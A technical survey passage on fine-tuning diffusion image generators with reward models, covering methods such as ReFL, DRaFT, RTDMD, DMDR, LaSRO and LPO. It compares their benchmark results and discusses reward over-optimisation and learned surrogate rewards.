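In 2023 the chain was 40 or 50 calls long, and storing the intermediate results of all of them took too much memory. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, avoided this with a method called reward feedback learning (ReFL). They first had the network predict the clean picture directly at each step of a 40-step path and scored the predictions. Up to step 15 all the scores were low. From about step 30 they separated good pictures from bad ones. ReFL therefore works as follows:

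1. Run the sampler, storing nothing, up to a random step between 30 and 40.
2. Make one call with storage switched on and predict the clean latent directly from it.
3. Decode and score the prediction, then backpropagate through that one call.

Xu and colleagues also kept training on real images with the ordinary denoising loss to limit overfitting. In a human ranking on 466 user prompts, ReFL's images beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 58.8% of comparisons, while images from reward-weighted regression beat them in 39.5%. The study did not include a policy-gradient method.

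Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scored the finished picture and differentiated through all 50 steps. Their method, DRaFT, saves memory by training only small LoRA matrices and by gradient checkpointing, which stores the latent that enters each step and reruns the network during the backward pass. Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers each total less than a million numbers, so the long chain mostly adds time. The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* describes a similar method called AlignProp.

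Clark and colleagues then proposed DRaFT-$K$, which backpropagates through only the last $K$ steps and treats the latent before them as fixed. The table gives average HPSv2 scores for Stable Diffusion 1.4 after training with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Training | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
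| DRaFT, last step | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Training with the complete gradient gave the worst results. Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as $K$ grows, and clipping them closed only part of the gap. The last-step gradient trains the model better, even though it is nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps and is therefore a poor estimate of the objective's true gradient. Training on it changes every sampling step, because all steps use the same weights. The images changed substantially only when the sampler used the new weights for at least 10 to 20 steps.

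DRaFT-LV, the best version, gets more training signal from each image by making two slightly noised copies of the finished latent, repeating the last denoising step on each, and summing the gradients. It learned about twice as fast as plain last-step training, with roughly 10% more computation.

Xu and colleagues reported that training only the last step was very unstable, which is why ReFL picks a random step. Clark and colleagues did not see this instability, perhaps because they trained LoRA matrices, which limit how much the model can change.

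Training on the reward's gradient was much faster than using policy gradients. With 45 animal names as prompts, the policy-gradient method DDPO needed 50,000 scored pictures to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4 out of 10, and Clark and colleagues reported that their own method was more than 200 times as fast. However, the task is easy to exploit. All the methods in this test improved the pictures at first but eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time.

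### Why a short chain helps

Differentiating the whole chain is practical when it has only one to four calls. *Hyper-SD* (2024) was an early case of ReFL applied to a distilled model. *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points to another advantage of few-step generators. On a slow model, ReFL has to skip the early steps because a clean picture predicted from a very noisy latent is too blurry for the reward network to score meaningfully. A few-step generator learns to predict a clean picture from each noise level it uses, including pure noise. ReFL can therefore train the call that determines the layout, using only the memory needed for a single call.

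The DMDR method trains on a reward and the distribution matching loss at the same time. It works even at one step, where the policy gradient is exactly zero. One-step SDXL distilled by distribution matching alone had a PickScore of 21.73, and DMDR raised it to 22.85. SDXL with 50 steps and ReFL reached 22.81. PickScore was held out in all these runs.

A short chain solves the memory problem, but it may not prevent exploding gradients, because one call to the distilled model can have as large a derivative as the many small steps it replaces combined.

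### Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching Distillation

Huang and colleagues combine the reward gradient with a policy gradient in Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching Distillation (RTDMD). They begin by changing what the student should imitate. In place of the teacher's distribution $p_T$, the target is a version tilted towards high rewards:

$$\tilde p(x \mid c) = \frac{p_T(x \mid c)\, e^{\beta r(x,c)}}{Z(c)} .$$

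This has the same form as the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, except that $\beta$ now multiplies the reward, so a larger value means a stronger pull towards it. Taking the logarithm of $\tilde p$ splits the divergence between student and target into

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, \tilde p) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_T) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[r(x,c)] + \log Z(c).$$

The first term is what distribution matching distillation already minimises, the middle term is the average reward, and the last term does not depend on the student. Distillation and reward fine-tuning therefore become two terms of one objective, and the distillation term acts as the KL penalty. This penalty uses the slow teacher as its reference, whereas most other methods use the distilled starting model.

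Training has two stages. The first lasts 1,500 updates and uses distillation alone, because a reward network's scores are not useful for the poor pictures an untrained student makes. The four-step sampler leaves noise in its intermediate latents, so Huang and colleagues match student and teacher only at noise levels above that of each latent. They also add a consistency loss to the fake model, which trains its prediction of the clean picture to equal the average of its predictions after one small denoising step. This helps the fake model track the student as it changes.

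The second stage has 1,000 updates. Each one does the following:

1. Generate 24 pictures per prompt, with separate noise in two of the three noisy steps and shared noise in the other.
2. Decode and score the pictures, and compute their group advantages.
3. Use the advantages for a policy gradient on the two steps with separate noise.
4. Hold the latent that enters the last call fixed, and backpropagate the score through the reward network, the decoder and that call.
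5. Update the fake model on the new pictures, compute the distribution matching gradient, and add the three gradients to update the student.

The latent in item 4 has to stay fixed because the policy gradient already accounts for the weights' influence on it. Backpropagating through the latent would count that influence twice.

The published formula puts the two reward gradients on different scales, because the policy gradient uses group advantages while the backpropagated part uses the raw score. If HPSv2 scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.02, dividing by it makes the policy gradient 50 times as large and leaves the backpropagated part unchanged. This could be one reason adding the last-step gradient helped so little in the ablation on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The consistency loss helped much more there, raising PickScore after both stages from 22.01 to 23.57.

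For the main comparison, Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on HPSv2 and on CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt. They held out PickScore and ImageReward.

| Generator | Network calls | HPSv2 | CLIPScore | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with guidance | 100 | 0.281 | 0.294 | 22.32 | 1.08 |
| Distilled without a reward (DMD2) | 4 | 0.295 | 0.291 | 22.14 | 1.17 |
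| RTDMD | 4 | 0.321 | 0.316 | 22.86 | 1.30 |

The team also applied RTDMD to the four-step version of FLUX.2 4B, with HPSv2, CLIPScore, PickScore and GenEval as rewards. GenEval rose from 0.77 to 0.90, and the held-out preference score HPSv3 rose from 12.9 to 15.6. GenEval2, a newer test of similar skills that was not used as a reward, rose only from 0.24 to 0.28. The four-step FLUX.2 9B scores 0.36 on GenEval2 without this training. Part of the GenEval gain therefore seems specific to GenEval.

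In a separate run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Huang and colleagues used GenEval as the only reward. GenEval has no gradient, so they dropped the part of training that backpropagates through the reward. The policy gradient trained the noisy steps, and the last step learned only from distillation and from sharing its weights with the other steps. The four-step model still scored 0.94, compared with 0.95 for Flow-GRPO at 40 steps with guidance and 0.92 for TDM-R1 at four steps. Huang and colleagues' model was weakest on object position, where it scored 0.87 and Flow-GRPO scored 0.99.

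Huang and colleagues did not test one- or two-step generators, where a policy gradient has little or nothing to train, so the result may not carry over to them.

### DMDR and GDMD

DMDR also introduces the reward in two stages. While the student's pictures are still poor, it multiplies the distribution matching gradient for each picture by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the highest reward in the batch. This weighting needs only reward scores and makes the student imitate the teacher more closely where the reward is high. Later, DMDR adds ReFL to the distillation loss. When Jiang and colleagues instead trained an already distilled model on the reward alone, the training reward rose highest, but the reward on new prompts levelled off and scores on a prompt-following benchmark collapsed.

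In *GDMD*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe their method as "gradient-based" reinforcement learning, but the gradient comes from distillation, and the method never differentiates the reward. The difference between the teacher's and the fake model's estimates shows where distillation would move a picture. GDMD applies that move to the latent, decodes the result and compares its score with the current picture's. A loss like DiffusionNFT's then pulls the student towards the moved picture if the score went up and pushes it away if the score went down.

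The two papers disagree on how useful the reward gradient is. Both teams trained four-step versions of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on a CLIP score and a human preference score (HPS). Both also compared ReFL against GRPO, which uses group advantages, and kept the distillation loss in each case. The table shows HPS on a common scale.

| Training | HPS, Jiang and colleagues | PickScore, Jiang and colleagues | HPS, Dong and colleagues | PickScore, Dong and colleagues |
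|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or without the reward loss | 28.8 | 21.01 | 28.9 | 21.62 |
| ReFL | 32.1 | 22.49 | 29.3 | 21.65 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 22.32 | 29.6 | 22.36 |

ReFL is slightly ahead in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but it barely improves the held-out PickScore in those of Dong and colleagues. Dong and colleagues' ReFL row has the same figures as their reproduction of DMDR, which is much weaker than the original. RTDMD's comparison table also contains these weak figures, so it overstates RTDMD's lead. Against DMDR's own published results, RTDMD scores higher on PickScore (22.86 to 22.49) and the same on HPS (32.1), although the two teams drew their test prompts separately. In the broader comparison by Lin and colleagues, reward gradients were the most effective option wherever they were available and computationally practical.

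### Where the reward gradient falls short

A trainer can sometimes rewrite a reward that has no gradient so that it becomes differentiable. For file size, Clark and colleagues programmed a differentiable version of JPEG compression and rewarded pictures that changed little when compressed and restored. To get more strawberries into a bowl of fruit, they used an object detector's continuous confidence scores instead of a count. Each rewrite takes expert work and changes what the reward measures.

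Memory can limit training even when the gradient exists. The decoder of SDXL ends in layers with 128 channels at full resolution. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, one such layer produces 134 million numbers, or 268 megabytes at 16 bits each, and backpropagation has to keep or recompute many arrays of this size. A large reward network needs further memory for its weights and intermediate results. Clark and colleagues tried to avoid rerunning the reward network for each slightly altered copy in DRaFT-LV by computing the pixel gradient once and reusing it. Training became unstable and the model learned little, possibly because the gradient for one picture is not valid even for a very similar one.

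The most serious weakness is that the change that raises the score fastest may be a pattern people hardly notice. Preference models such as PickScore shrink a picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves 150,528 numbers. Suppose the score's slope with respect to each number is either 0.001 or -0.001. Shifting every number by 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, in whichever direction raises the score then adds 0.6 to it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.6 implies that 65% of people should prefer the new picture, although they could barely tell it from the old one. A random shift of the same size typically changes the score by less than 0.002. Backpropagation finds such patterns directly, whereas a policy gradient relies on random variation and so finds them slowly.

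Real generators can't set every pixel freely, but Clark and colleagues saw related effects. They trained a generator to make an image classifier label its bears, dogs and mice as cats. The animals kept their shapes but took on cat-like textures. When a generator was trained too long to make hard-to-compress pictures, it filled them with fine texture and lost the subject. With CLIP similarity as the reward, the score kept rising while the pictures got worse. Few-step models have the same problem. For example, reward-guided consistency distillation can produce high-frequency noise.

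Gains also transfer poorly between preference models. Last-step DRaFT training on HPSv2 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077, but training on PickScore raised it by only 0.018, even though both reward networks started from the same CLIP model. Some of this gap reflects differences between the two groups of annotators. The rest is probably improvement that appears only in the score of the network used in training.

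## A learned stand-in for the reward in latent space

A surrogate reward is a network trained to predict the target reward's scores. Fine-tuning uses the surrogate's gradient instead of the target's, so the target can be non-differentiable, such as a spelling check or a user's vote. If the surrogate takes the latent as input, the gradient doesn't have to pass through the decoder either. A surrogate may also help with a differentiable target when following the target's own gradient produces patterns that raise the score without improving the image.

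### Reward-guided consistency distillation

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, turned to a surrogate after running into this problem. They distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1 into an LCM and raised a reward during the distillation itself. Each step of consistency distillation already produces a clean prediction $\hat z$ from a noisy latent. They decoded this prediction, scored it and subtracted the score from the distillation loss:

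$$L = L_{\text{LCM}} - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[ r(D(\hat z), c) \big].$$

The gradient passes through only one call to the student. When the reward was a CLIP text-matching score or HPSv2.1, people preferred the student's two-step pictures to the teacher's 50-step pictures.

Training with ImageReward filled the pictures with high-frequency noise, and four-step FID rose from 19.1 to 42.7. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, although it was not the training reward. Li and colleagues suspect that the noise doesn't lower this score because HPSv2.1 shrinks each picture before scoring it. That may be right, but shrinking can't be the whole reason the noise appears. HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore all shrink pictures to the same size as ImageReward, and none of them produced the noise as a training reward, even with a very large $\beta$.

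Li and colleagues then put a latent proxy model $R$ between the LCM and the reward. It combines CLIP's text encoder with a new encoder for latents, which they trained from scratch on captioned images. Each training step supplies three latents for the same prompt: a real image, the student's prediction and the prediction of the student's slowly updated copy. For each of the three pairs, the proxy and the target reward both give a probability of preferring $z_i$ to $z_j$,

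$$P_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{R(z_i,c) - R(z_j,c)}{\tau_R}\right), \qquad Q_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(D(z_i),c) - r(D(z_j),c)}{\tau_r}\right),$$

where $\tau_R$ and $\tau_r$ are constants. Training the proxy minimises the KL divergence between the two, and the LCM follows the proxy's gradient. The target reward supplies only scores, so it could be non-differentiable, but all the experiments used differentiable rewards.

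The table shows four-step results. The HPSv2.1 figures are averages over four prompt styles. An LCM without a reward scores 20.2, with an FID of 19.1.

| Training reward | HPSv2.1, direct gradient | HPSv2.1, through proxy | FID, direct gradient | FID, through proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 29.1 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 16.3 |
| ImageReward | 31.7 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 17.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 34.0 | 28.2 | 25.1 | 17.5 |

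The proxy removed the noise and brought FID below that of the plain LCM, but the gain in HPSv2.1 was about half as large. Following the true gradient less strongly might have had a similar effect. Li and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal reward, so the table does not show how much of the effect comes from the proxy filtering out noise and how much from slower optimisation.

### The surrogate network in LaSRO

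Jia and colleagues developed latent-space surrogate reward optimisation (LaSRO) to address the three obstacles that policy gradients face in two-step generation. The method fine-tunes an already distilled generator, specifically to produce images in one or two steps.

Jia and colleagues built the surrogate from part of a pretrained diffusion network, Segmind-Vega, which is a smaller model distilled from SDXL. Networks in the SDXL family have an encoder half that condenses the latent into a small set of features, a middle block, and a decoder half that expands the features again. They kept the encoder half and middle block and added a small head, made of a few convolution layers and a linear layer, that outputs a single number $R_\psi(z, c)$ for a latent $z$ and prompt $c$. Training adjusts all the weights $\psi$, including those of the pretrained part.

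A diffusion network is a natural choice for the stand-in because it normally takes latents as input. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that such a network has already learned how images relate to text and can interpret latents at every noise level.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this kind of backbone predicts human choices. Their reward model, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, picked the picture people preferred in 71.5% of pairs, averaged over four test sets. PickScore was right in 69.5% of pairs, and HPSv3, which uses a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model, in 74.8%.

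Liu and colleagues' results also point to a possible weakness in LaSRO, which scores clean latents. Accuracy was highest when they added a moderate amount of noise before scoring, and it fell for clean latents. A version trained only on clean latents averaged 64.9%, while one trained with the same loss on all noise levels averaged 70.7%. Most of the difference came from one unfamiliar test set. On pictures like those in training, the two were almost equal, at 74.4% and 75.1%. The weakness may matter less for LaSRO because its surrogate mainly has to rank pictures from the generator it trains on.

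### Learning from ranked pairs

Pre-training fits the surrogate to the target reward while the generator stays fixed. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and $N_s$ samples of starting noise, and run the generator's first call on each. This gives $N_s$ clean latents $z_1$.
2. Add fresh noise to each and run the second call, which gives $N_s$ latents $z_2$.
3. Decode all the latents and score the pictures with the target reward.
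4. Choose the best and worst of the $z_1$ latents as one pair, and the best and worst of the $z_2$ latents as another.
5. Update the surrogate on both pairs.

With $z^w$ for the better latent and $z^l$ for the worse, the loss is

$$L_{\text{surr}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\psi(z^w, c) - R_\psi(z^l, c)\big)\Big].$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss for training a preference model, with the target reward in the role of the annotator.

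Suppose the prompt is "a red cup and a blue plate", and the reward is the share of four yes/no checks that a picture passes. The best picture passes all four, for a reward of 1. The worst fails one check because its plate is red, so its reward is 0.75. The surrogate still ranks them in the wrong order, scoring the better picture 0.2 and the worse one 0.8. It gives the correct order a probability of $\sigma(-0.6) = 0.35$, so the loss is 1.04. The loss pushes the better picture's score up and the worse one's down, each with strength $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. If later updates move the scores to 0.9 and 0.1, the probability rises to $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, the loss falls to 0.37 and the push weakens to 0.31.

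The loss uses only the order of the two rewards, so scores of 1 and 0.75 give the same result as 1 and 0. The surrogate's own scores therefore have no fixed scale. With human annotators, disagreement limits how far apart the surrogate's scores for two pictures can drift. A deterministic reward always ranks a given pair the same way, so the loss keeps shrinking as the gap between the surrogate's scores grows. The proxy of Li and colleagues avoids this because its target is a probability. If the reward's scores give $Q = 0.73$, the loss is lowest when $P$ is also 0.73.

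Ranking also does not require the network to learn how hard each prompt is, because the ranking loss uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. A network that predicts the scores themselves has to learn this, even though it does not help the generator, which can change the picture but not the prompt.

Choosing the best and worst of several pictures matters most for coarse rewards. If 80% of pictures pass a single yes/no check, two random pictures get the same score 68% of the time and give no pair to learn from. With six pictures, all the scores are equal only 26% of the time. Jia and colleagues used $N_s = 6$ for their non-differentiable rewards. For ImageReward they state $N_s = 1$. This can't be the number of pictures if each group has a best and a worst, so it may be the number of pairs.

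Training on the pairs gives the surrogate a slope even where the reward is flat. On a sign that should read "OPEN", the text-recognition program might read the E as an F until its bottom stroke is dark enough. Below that threshold the reward is flat, but across many pictures, those with darker strokes win more often. A smooth network that learns this will usually score a slightly darker stroke slightly higher, on both sides of the threshold.

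A surrogate can order every training pair correctly and still have a misleading slope between the samples, especially in directions where the samples hardly differ. The pretrained backbone helps because its features already respond to objects, colours and shapes.

Pre-training the surrogate for ImageReward took 30,000 steps. Jia and colleagues then started from this surrogate to train new ones for two non-differentiable rewards, which took only 2,000 and 10,000 further steps. This saves time but may carry some of ImageReward's preferences into the new surrogates.

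### Updating the generator and refreshing the surrogate

The second stage alternates between the two networks. The generator's loss is

$$L_{\text{gen}} = c_0\, L_{\text{LCM}} \;-\; c_1\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(R_\psi(z_1, c))\big] \;-\; c_2\, \mathbb{E}\big[S(R_\psi(z_2, c))\big],$$

where $S$ normalises and clips the surrogate's scores. In the published formula, the reward terms have plus signs. Because the algorithm minimises the loss, those signs would make the reward fall, so they are almost certainly a slip. The weights are $c_0 = 500$, $c_1 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 1$. The $z_2$ term supplies a gradient for the final call. The $z_1$ term trains the generator to make good pictures in a single step.

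Jia and colleagues use the original consistency distillation loss, $L_{\text{LCM}}$, in place of a KL penalty. They compute it on 700,000 images they had generated with SDXL for the distillation.

The function $S$ deals with the missing scale of the surrogate's scores. It uses a running mean $m$ of the scores and a running 90th percentile $q$ of their distance above that mean:

$$S(R) = \min\left(\frac{R - m}{q},\; 1\right).$$

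Suppose $m = 2$ and $q = 1.5$. A latent with a score of 2.6 gets $0.6/1.5 = 0.4$, and its gradient is the surrogate's gradient divided by 1.5. A latent with a score of 3.8 would get 1.2, which the function clips to 1, so its gradient is zero. About a tenth of the latents are above the limit at any time, and the generator stops improving them. There is no lower limit, so latents with low scores always receive a gradient. The mean is a constant, so it disappears on differentiation and affects only where the clipping begins. Unlike the baseline in a policy gradient, it does not reduce the variance of the update.

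The pictures change as the generator improves, and a surrogate trained only on old pictures may score new ones inaccurately. During the generator's updates, the trainer scores the new pictures with the target reward and stores the best and worst pairs. The surrogate then trains on these pairs, and the trainer empties the store before the cycle repeats. Generator and surrogate updates alternate in a ratio of 1 to 1 for ImageReward, 10 to 20 for one of the non-differentiable rewards, and 10 to 50 for the other. The surrogate's learning rate is about 300 times lower in this stage than in pre-training, so each round of training changes it only slightly.

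### Results

Most of the experiments used an LCM distilled from SSD-1B, which generates a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in two steps, taking about 0.15 seconds on an A100. Jia and colleagues treated ImageReward as a black box and withheld its gradient from every method they compared. They trained on about 840,000 varied prompts and tested on prompts from MJHQ-30K, a separate collection covering ten common image categories.

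The comparison includes RLCM and PSO, the policy-gradient and preference methods for distilled models. It also includes GORS-LCM, which generates six images for each prompt, keeps the best and trains on it with the distillation loss.

| Generator | Steps | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| LCM, before fine-tuning | 1 | 0.609 |
| LCM, before fine-tuning | 2 | 0.781 |
| LCM with PSO | 2 | 0.821 |
| LCM with RLCM | 2 | 0.830 |
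| LCM with filter-and-distil | 2 | 0.836 |
| LCM with LaSRO | 1 | 0.946 |
| LCM with LaSRO | 2 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo, before fine-tuning | 1 | 0.817 |
| SDXL-Turbo, before fine-tuning | 2 | 0.839 |
| SDXL-Turbo with LaSRO | 1 | 0.904 |
| SDXL-Turbo with LaSRO | 2 | 0.957 |

LaSRO raises the LCM's two-step score by 0.217, about four times the gain of the next best method. It raises the one-step score by 0.337, and the fine-tuned LCM scores higher with one step than the original did with two.

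The SDXL-Turbo results show that LaSRO does not depend on consistency distillation. SDXL-Turbo's original training loss needs a discriminator that its developers never released, so Jia and colleagues ran LaSRO without a distillation loss. To limit over-optimisation, they cut the generator's learning rate by a factor of 300.

The table shows how much each method raises the reward it was trained on, and includes no held-out preference scores or human ratings. The team reported the checkpoint with the lowest FID for each method. This guards against the worst over-optimisation, though optimising ImageReward harder still reduces fidelity. The team also tuned the competing methods itself.

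Two more experiments used rewards that return only a score. For attribute binding, a question-answering model checks whether each object in the prompt is present and has the right attribute, and the reward is the share of "yes" answers. The training and test prompts came from a benchmark of about 3,000 attribute-binding prompts. The benchmark's own score averages the model's probability of "yes", but Jia and colleagues chose the harder yes/no version. For text alignment, the reward compares a machine-written caption of the image with the prompt, as in DDPO's fourth task.

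LaSRO improved both scores and did better than filter-and-distil, which did better than RLCM and PSO. Jia and colleagues show these results as training curves, without listing final scores. These results are the most relevant to the method's main purpose, but they are less precise than those for ImageReward, which already has a gradient.

### Removing parts of the method

Jia and colleagues also tested variants of LaSRO on the two-step LCM, with ImageReward as the target. The full version did best in every comparison, which they again show as curves.

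Two variants replaced the diffusion backbone with CLIP or BLIP networks of similar size. The diffusion backbone proved the better choice for a latent-space surrogate, but this does not establish that diffusion training gives a better understanding of images in general, because CLIP and BLIP had been trained on pixels and also had to adapt to SDXL's latents.

Another variant left out the refresh, so the surrogate was never trained on images from the improved generator. This variant performed worse, which supports the idea that a surrogate becomes outdated as the generator changes.

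The team also tried the training scheme of Li and colleagues, which adds a random amount of noise to training pictures and rewards the generator's clean predictions. A two-step generator uses only two noise levels, so most of this scheme's updates train it on inputs that never occur in use. LaSRO instead trains on the latents that the generator produces in a normal two-step run. Removing the reward for the first call's picture, by setting $c_1 = 0$, also made the two-step results worse.

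Surprisingly, the variant that replaced the surrogate with ImageReward itself and used its true gradient also did worse than the surrogate. It did not produce the high-frequency noise that Li and colleagues had seen with this reward. Jia and colleagues attribute the absence of noise to fine-tuning after distillation.

### The link to value-based reinforcement learning

Jia and colleagues explain part of LaSRO's success by a connection to value-based reinforcement learning. Methods of this kind learn a function $Q(s, a)$ that estimates the total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They commonly train it with the temporal-difference loss,

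$$L_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')\big)^2\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The estimate for an early action thus learns from the estimate for the action that follows.

In a two-step generator, each call is an action that produces a clean latent, and the target reward can score both. Jia and colleagues treat the surrogate $R_\psi$ as the $Q$ function and set $\gamma = 0$. The loss then becomes

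$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_\psi(z_1,c) - r(D(z_1),c)\big)^2\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R_\psi(z_2,c) - r(D(z_2),c)\big)^2\Big].$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the term that distinguishes value learning from fitting a reward model, so the score of the first latent no longer depends on what the second call produces from it. This leaves ordinary regression on the scores of individual pictures, which LaSRO replaces with a ranking loss.

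The difference can change which latent the surrogate ranks higher. Suppose one first-call picture is blurry but has the right layout. It scores 0.5, and the second call turns it into a picture that scores 0.9. Another is sharper but is missing an object, and it scores 0.6 both before and after the second call. The surrogate ranks the sharper picture higher, although the blurry one leads to a better two-step picture. Jia and colleagues justify their choice by saying that they care equally about one-step and two-step results. This reason does not apply to someone who needs only two-step pictures. Luo and colleagues later trained a surrogate for the noisy samples between the steps.

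The second stage more closely resembles an actor-critic method, and Jia and colleagues present it that way on their project page. In such methods, a learned critic evaluates an actor's actions and helps to improve them. In some versions for continuous actions, the actor follows the critic's gradient, as the generator follows the surrogate's. These versions can work without action probabilities, which is what matters most for a deterministic last call.

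Jia and colleagues also credit "off-policy" exploration, meaning that the surrogate can learn from samples that the current generator would not produce. The ranking loss allows this because it needs no probabilities and can use pictures from any source, but LaSRO's pairs come from the current generator or from one at most a few updates older. The exploration they describe consists of varying the starting noise, which DDPO also does.

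### Why a surrogate might beat the true gradient

It seems odd that an approximation of ImageReward should raise ImageReward faster than its own gradient. One explanation is that the true gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood of each picture. Take a reward that depends on a single number $x$,

$$r(x) = x + 0.1 \sin(50x).$$

The ripple changes the score by at most 0.1, but the slope is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which varies between −4 and 6. At 44% of points the slope is negative, so a small step along the gradient lowers $x$. When two samples are 0.5 apart, the one with the larger $x$ scores at least 0.3 more, so the ranking is always right. A smooth surrogate that learns from such pairs will have a positive slope almost everywhere. Differences between whole pictures are much larger than the fine patterns that a pixel gradient can exploit, and choosing the best and worst of several pictures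 makes those differences even larger.

Jia and colleagues added artificial noise to the target reward's scores and found that LaSRO was fairly robust to it. The surrogate averages over many comparisons, so occasional wrong labels have little effect on its gradient.

The refresh may also help because, when the generator starts producing a pattern that the surrogate overrates, the next comparisons with the target reward can correct the error. A fixed reward model, by contrast, keeps its flaws for the whole run. But the refresh corrects only disagreements between surrogate and target, so if the target reward scores a bad pattern highly, the surrogate will learn to do the same.

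Jia and colleagues suggest that a latent-space surrogate may also capture detail better, because the latent represents the whole image, while many preference models shrink the image first. This argument is weaker when the surrogate is trained to predict the scores of one of those models, because those scores don't reflect fine detail and so provide no information about which detail is good.

In the two direct comparisons, Li and colleagues got much larger score gains from the true gradients than from their proxy, while Jia and colleagues got a larger gain from the surrogate. Several differences between the methods could explain this. Li and colleagues trained their latent encoder from scratch and used it during distillation, whereas LaSRO starts from a pretrained diffusion network, learns the reward for 30,000 steps and then fine-tunes a finished generator. The results also depend on how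 strongly each team optimized along the true gradient. Only Jia and colleagues' experiment, which used one generator and one reward, supports the claim that a surrogate can do better.

Liu and colleagues provide indirect support from a many-step model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They fine-tuned it with ReFL for 150 updates, using either their latent reward model or HPSv3, which scores pixels. The held-out PickScore rose faster with the latent model. The latent model learned directly from human choices, so it is not a surrogate for HPSv3, but the result suggests that a latent-space gradient can be easier to follow. They warn that a latent reward may overlook flaws that appear only in the decoded pixels, and in long runs they saw unwanted objects and drifting styles. A latent reward is also tied to one latent space, so it may not work for a generator with a different encoder.

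### Memory and training time

For large generators, saving memory can be a stronger reason to use a surrogate than accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that their latent model used 51% less peak memory than HPSv3 in a single ReFL update at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

The difference is far greater in video. In *DOLLAR*, Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a four-step generator that makes 128-frame clips. Backpropagation through HPSv2 or PickScore took more than 90 gigabytes for one clip, so they could not use ReFL or DRaFT on their hardware. Their surrogate has 763,009 parameters and needs 26 megabytes. They train it alongside the generator, with a squared-error loss on both real and generated samples.

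They compared the surrogate with DDPO, which could use only two of the four steps because of memory limits. With HPSv2 as the target, the surrogate reached 0.276 and DDPO 0.271. With PickScore, both reached 0.207. On a broad video benchmark, the surrogate was ahead in the HPSv2 runs (81.96 to 81.29) and slightly behind in the PickScore runs (81.71 to 81.84). The small surrogate made gradient training possible, but its advantage over two-step DDPO was slight.

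LaSRO's surrogate is much larger. For ImageReward, pre-training took about 12 hours and fine-tuning about 48 hours on eight H100 processors, or about 480 processor-hours in total. A second reward takes less compute to add, because its surrogate can start from the existing one.

When each score costs money, the number of scores may matter more than the hours. Each prompt needs at least four scored pictures, a best and a worst from each of the two calls. Even with one prompt per step, 30,000 steps of pre-training need at least 120,000 scores before the generator changes. A program that checks spelling can supply these cheaply, but a paid online judge or a panel of people would make this stage expensive.

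## A learned reward for every generation step

LaSRO's surrogate scores the first call's picture as if it were the final one. Scoring an early call's output by the final picture it leads to would train that call better. In a four-step generator, three noisy latents lie between the starting noise and the final picture, and none can be scored directly. TDM-R1, by Luo and colleagues, learns a reward for every latent on the path using only the scores of finished pictures.

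### Noisy latents in slow models

An older method, used by ReFL, scores a noisy latent by predicting the clean picture from it and passing the prediction to a preference model. Predictions from very noisy latents are too blurred to score, so *step-by-step preference optimisation* (SPO) leaves out the noisiest quarter of the schedule.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* introduces latent preference optimisation (LPO), which replaces the preference model with a network that takes the noisy latent as input. The network consists of a diffusion model's text encoder and image layers, and it scores a latent by how similar its features are to the prompt's. Training encodes pairs of pictures from Pick-a-Pic, adds the same amount of noise to both pictures in a pair and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their scores.

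This assumes that the preferred picture is still better after noise has hidden part of it. The order may reverse if people chose it for its fine detail even though it matched the prompt less well. Such cases are common, as over 70% of the preferred pictures score lower than their rivals on either an aesthetic score or a CLIP text-matching score. The LPO team kept only the 168,539 of 511,840 pairs in which the preferred picture matched the prompt at least as well as its rival and looked no more than slightly worse. Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.48 on GenEval with this filter and 0.46 without it. In a later latent reward model, Liu and colleagues instead treat comparisons between noisier latents as less certain.

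To fine-tune the generator, LPO draws four candidates for the next latent from the same current latent. If the best and worst candidates differ enough in score, it trains the generator on that pair with a DPO loss for that step. On SDXL with 20 steps, LPO raised ImageReward from 0.48 to 1.22 and GenEval from 0.49 to 0.59. Training took 92 hours on A100 processors, including training the reward model, while Diffusion-DPO needed 2,560.

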